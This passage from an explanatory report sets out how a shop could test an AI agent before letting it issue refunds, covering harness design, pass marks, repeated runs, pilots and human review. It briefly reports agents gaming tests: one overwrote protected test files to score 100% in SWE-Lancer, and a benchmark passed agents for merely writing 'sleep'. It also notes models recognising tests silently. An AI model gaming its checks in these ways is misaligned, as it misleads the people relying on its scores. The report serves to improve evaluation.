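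The shop also needs a separate set of requests for improving the prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, calls tuning on the final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but adds that the absolute sizes usually matter more than the percentages. The shop probably needs no more than 100 requests for tuning. The final test set should stay private, and nobody working on the prompt should see it.

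### Fixing the harness

The test should use a copy of the order database and the same model version, prompt, tools and reasoning effort as the live system. The shop should also record which company runs the model, because the Network warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

After each run, a program can compare the database with the answer key. It should check both the records that should change and those that should not, or it will miss an agent that refunds the right order but also cancels another. The agent must not be able to access the grading program. In SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the test files in a password-protected archive without knowing the password, and score 100% without solving any tasks.

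Before running the model, evaluators can check the test harness with three simple scripts. A script that does nothing and one that refunds everyone should both score poorly. A script that follows the answer key should pass every request, and if it fails one, the test for that request is faulty.

### Setting the pass mark

The managers should write down the pass mark before the first run, because it is tempting afterwards to dismiss some failures as unfair. The Network considers this kind of preregistration best practice.

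Showing a failure rate under 2% at 95% confidence takes 149 independent requests without a failure, by the method used for the repair messages. But a test that allows no failures will often reject a good model. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of passing. Allowing a few failures takes more requests but makes the test less likely to reject a good model.

| Different requests | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is 1% | Chance of passing if it is 0.5% |
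|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 22% | 47% |
| 236 | 1 | 32% | 67% |
| 386 | 3 | 46% | 87% |

In all three tests, a model with a 2% failure rate has at most a 5% chance of passing. The shop chooses the test with 386 requests, which allows up to three failures, and counts only the first run of each request.

### Rewording the requests and breaking the tools

Staff rewrite 100 of the requests as customers would write them, including angry, vague and badly spelled versions, and check that each version still calls for the same decision. They also write pairs of requests that call for different decisions, such as a return on the last day of the refund period and one a day later.

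The most important tool failure to test is a timeout that happens after a refund has gone through. The agent sees an error, tries again and refunds the customer twice. Even if fifty tests produced no double refunds, the failure rate could still be as high as 6%. The payment software should therefore also reject a second refund for the same item.

### Why 750 runs can count as 250

The shop also runs 150 of the requests five times each. The five runs of a request form a cluster, as translations of a single question do, so the 750 runs provide less information than 750 independent requests would.

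The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results within a cluster are. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if every request has the same chance of failure, and 1 if each request either always passes or always fails. With *k* runs per request,

effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

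If ρ is 0.5, the 750 runs are equivalent to 750/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 250 independent runs. If none of them failed, we can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1.2%. Treating all 750 runs as independent would put that limit at 0.4%, which is too low.

Each extra run of the same 150 requests adds less precision than the one before. At this correlation, the effective number of independent runs can never exceed 150/0.5 = 300. The shop could match that limit by running 300 different requests once each.

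The shop also can't calculate ρ from a test in which nothing fails, because the results don't vary. It could borrow an estimate from the tuning requests, where the model probably made some mistakes, but the safest choice is to count 150 requests as 150 observations. Published values may not apply. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports correlations of 39% to 46%, but these seem to measure differences between agent set-ups, not between tasks. If the test does produce failures, free software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate error margins that allow for repeated runs.

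Repeated runs are more useful for finding and understanding failures. If the model gets a request wrong one time in five, a single run has a 20% chance of revealing the failure, while five runs have a 67% chance. Repeated runs also show whether failures are concentrated in certain requests, which staff could take over. NIST compared two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about a table of penguins, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about formal logic, the difficulty varied less and the models were less consistent. The shop can easily pick out requests to send to staff only if its results resemble those for the penguin questions.

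### Reading the logs

Someone should read the full record of every failure and of 50 randomly chosen passes. With only three failures allowed in 386, a few grading mistakes could change the result. If any of the 50 passes was graded wrongly, the shop should read the records of all the passes.

The logs may also include remarks by the model that it was in a test, perhaps because every customer in the copied database had the same placeholder email address. The Network recommends reporting such remarks, but warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

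### A pilot, then regular checks

Past requests can't include next month's products or a new kind of fraud, so the next step is a pilot in which the model proposes a decision and staff make the final one. Staff should decide a random half of the requests before seeing the model's proposal, because people may accept a reasonable-looking suggestion without much thought. After two weeks, the shop would have about 1,000 independent comparisons. If the model failed on no more than 12 of them, the results would support a failure rate under 2%.

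If the model passes, it can start issuing refunds alone, while staff check 50 random decisions a week, including refusals. The managers could investigate whenever staff find two or more mistakes in a week. If the failure rate jumped from 0.5% to 5%, they would have a 72% chance of noticing in the first week, and at the normal rate they would get a false alarm in fewer than 3% of weeks. NIST sees a growing need to monitor deployed systems and published a report on the challenges of doing so in March 2026.

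The shop should repeat the main test on recent requests whenever the model, prompt, tools or refund policy changes. But repeated testing gives bad versions more chances to pass. If ten successive versions all had a 2% failure rate, the chance of at least one passing would be about 40%. The shop therefore still needs the weekly checks after a successful retest.

### If a person checks every refund

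The plan changes if staff approve every refund, because only the mistakes they miss then count as failures. If they catch 80% of the model's mistakes, the model can be wrong up to 10% of the time and the final failure rate will still be no more than 2%. Showing that the model is wrong less than 10% of the time takes only 29 requests without a mistake.

The shop then has to measure how many mistakes staff catch. It could add 50 deliberately wrong proposals to their normal work, without telling them which ones. If they catch 40, the true catch rate could be from about 67% to 89%. At 67%, the shop could accept a model error rate of only about 6%. Reviewers may become less careful once the model is nearly always right, so the shop should keep adding wrong proposals after the pilot.

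A person who checks every refund the model approves still won't see the customers it refused. Staff would have to check refusals too, or the shop would need to test refusals to the original 2% standard.

Checking also reduces the savings. If staff take one minute to approve a proposal, instead of three to handle the request themselves, the shop saves $1,000 a week rather than up to $1,500. The pilot should therefore time staff on requests with and without a proposal.

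Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for work with a person involved but inadequate for full automation, and that evaluators should state which use their results support.

### How published guidance would help

Most of the published checklists are for people who build or run benchmarks, so they cover only part of the shop's decision.

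*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and makes eight recommendations for improving construct validity. It applies these to GSM8K and judges the benchmark a generally valid test of school maths, but calls for more clarity when people use it to test logical reasoning. A shop needs the same caution when it uses a model's score on airline bookings to predict the model's refund decisions.

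*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria based on published literature and interviews with more than 20 people, including policymakers, developers and users. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), NIST announced AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide for developers, outside evaluators and organisations that use AI.

| Guidance | Most useful to the shop for | What the shop still needs |
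|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Defining what to measure, choosing representative tasks and analysing errors | A pass mark based on its own costs |
| Reuel and colleagues | Judging whether a public benchmark is well made and maintained | Evidence from its own requests |
| Zhu and colleagues | Finding impossible tasks, shortcuts and bad grading in agent tests | The cost of each kind of mistake |
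| NIST, AI 800-2 draft | Choosing objectives, running benchmarks and reporting results | A firmer requirement for repeated runs |
| NIST, AI 800-3 | Separating variation between questions from variation between runs | The requests and the answer key |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Separating tuning from testing, keeping logs and checking graders | Advice on agents and on interpreting results, both outside its scope |

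NIST's draft AI 800-2 treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their comment on the draft, Princeton researchers ask NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, add tests of the agent's confidence, and recommend reporting the worst outcomes as well as averages. Their own reliability metrics measure many of these things, so they have an interest in NIST's decision, but a shop that lets software pay out money does need to know about the worst outcomes.

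### Whether anyone follows the guidance

Benchmark makers have often skipped these steps. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About half (53.4%) gave evidence that they measured what they claimed to, and 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting. Reuel and colleagues found that most of the 24 benchmarks they assessed didn't report statistical significance or make results easy to replicate. None of the ten agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed met all of the study's reporting criteria.

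Most of the benchmarks are older than the checklists, so these figures don't show that people ignore them. Judging compliance is also partly subjective. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers for *Measuring what Matters*, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

There is better evidence that a checklist can correct a score. Zhu and colleagues applied theirs to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. For one kind of attack, the benchmark checked the database log for a "sleep" command, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere, even if the command never ran. Fixing this removed an overestimate of 32.5 percentage points. A buyer relying on the old score would have greatly overestimated what the agents could do, although the study didn't test whether the corrected score changed anyone's decision.

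Governments are also starting to link evaluation to purchasing. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and has an agreement to support testing during federal procurement. In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on another draft, AI 200-2. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. This method is much closer to what the shop needs than a benchmark checklist is.

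### Cost, speed and secrecy

The plan would cost about $4,500. If two employees each spend five minutes on each of 546 requests (386 for the main test, 100 for tuning and 60 risky ones), their time costs about $2,700. Setting up the test and reading the logs might take another 50 hours, or $1,500, and about 1,200 model runs at 25 cents each would cost $300.

If the model is wrong 0.5% of the time, the shop saves about $1,125 a week after paying for mistakes and weekly checks, so the test pays for itself in about four weeks. A shop with 50 requests a week would save at most $75 a week and take over a year to recover the cost of the test, so it should probably keep deciding refunds by hand. The Network says it is still an open question what evaluators with limited resources should prioritise. For this decision, the calculations above suggest cutting repeated runs before cutting the number of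 different requests.

Speed is a more serious problem, because developers release new models every few weeks. A shop that ran the full pilot for every release could spend much of the year on pilots. But most of the preparation doesn't depend on the model, so the shop can reuse its harness, pass mark and definition of failure, and needs only new requests and answers. It can also skip releases, since a slightly better model may not save enough to justify a retest. The shop may still have to switch if the provider withdraws the old version, so before committing to any version, the managers should ask how long it will stay available.

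The third objection is that outsiders can't check a private test. This matters less when the shop is only making its own decision, because it has the requests and bears the consequences of mistakes. It matters more if the shop, or the company selling the model, uses the result to reassure customers. The shop could then publish its definition of failure, the number of requests, the pass mark and the results, and let an independent auditor inspect a sample of the requests with personal details removed.

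A public body can also hold the hidden data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen. The programme will start with models that process both images and text, so it won't help with refunds yet. Outsiders would still have to trust NIST's answer key, but NIST isn't selling the models it tests.
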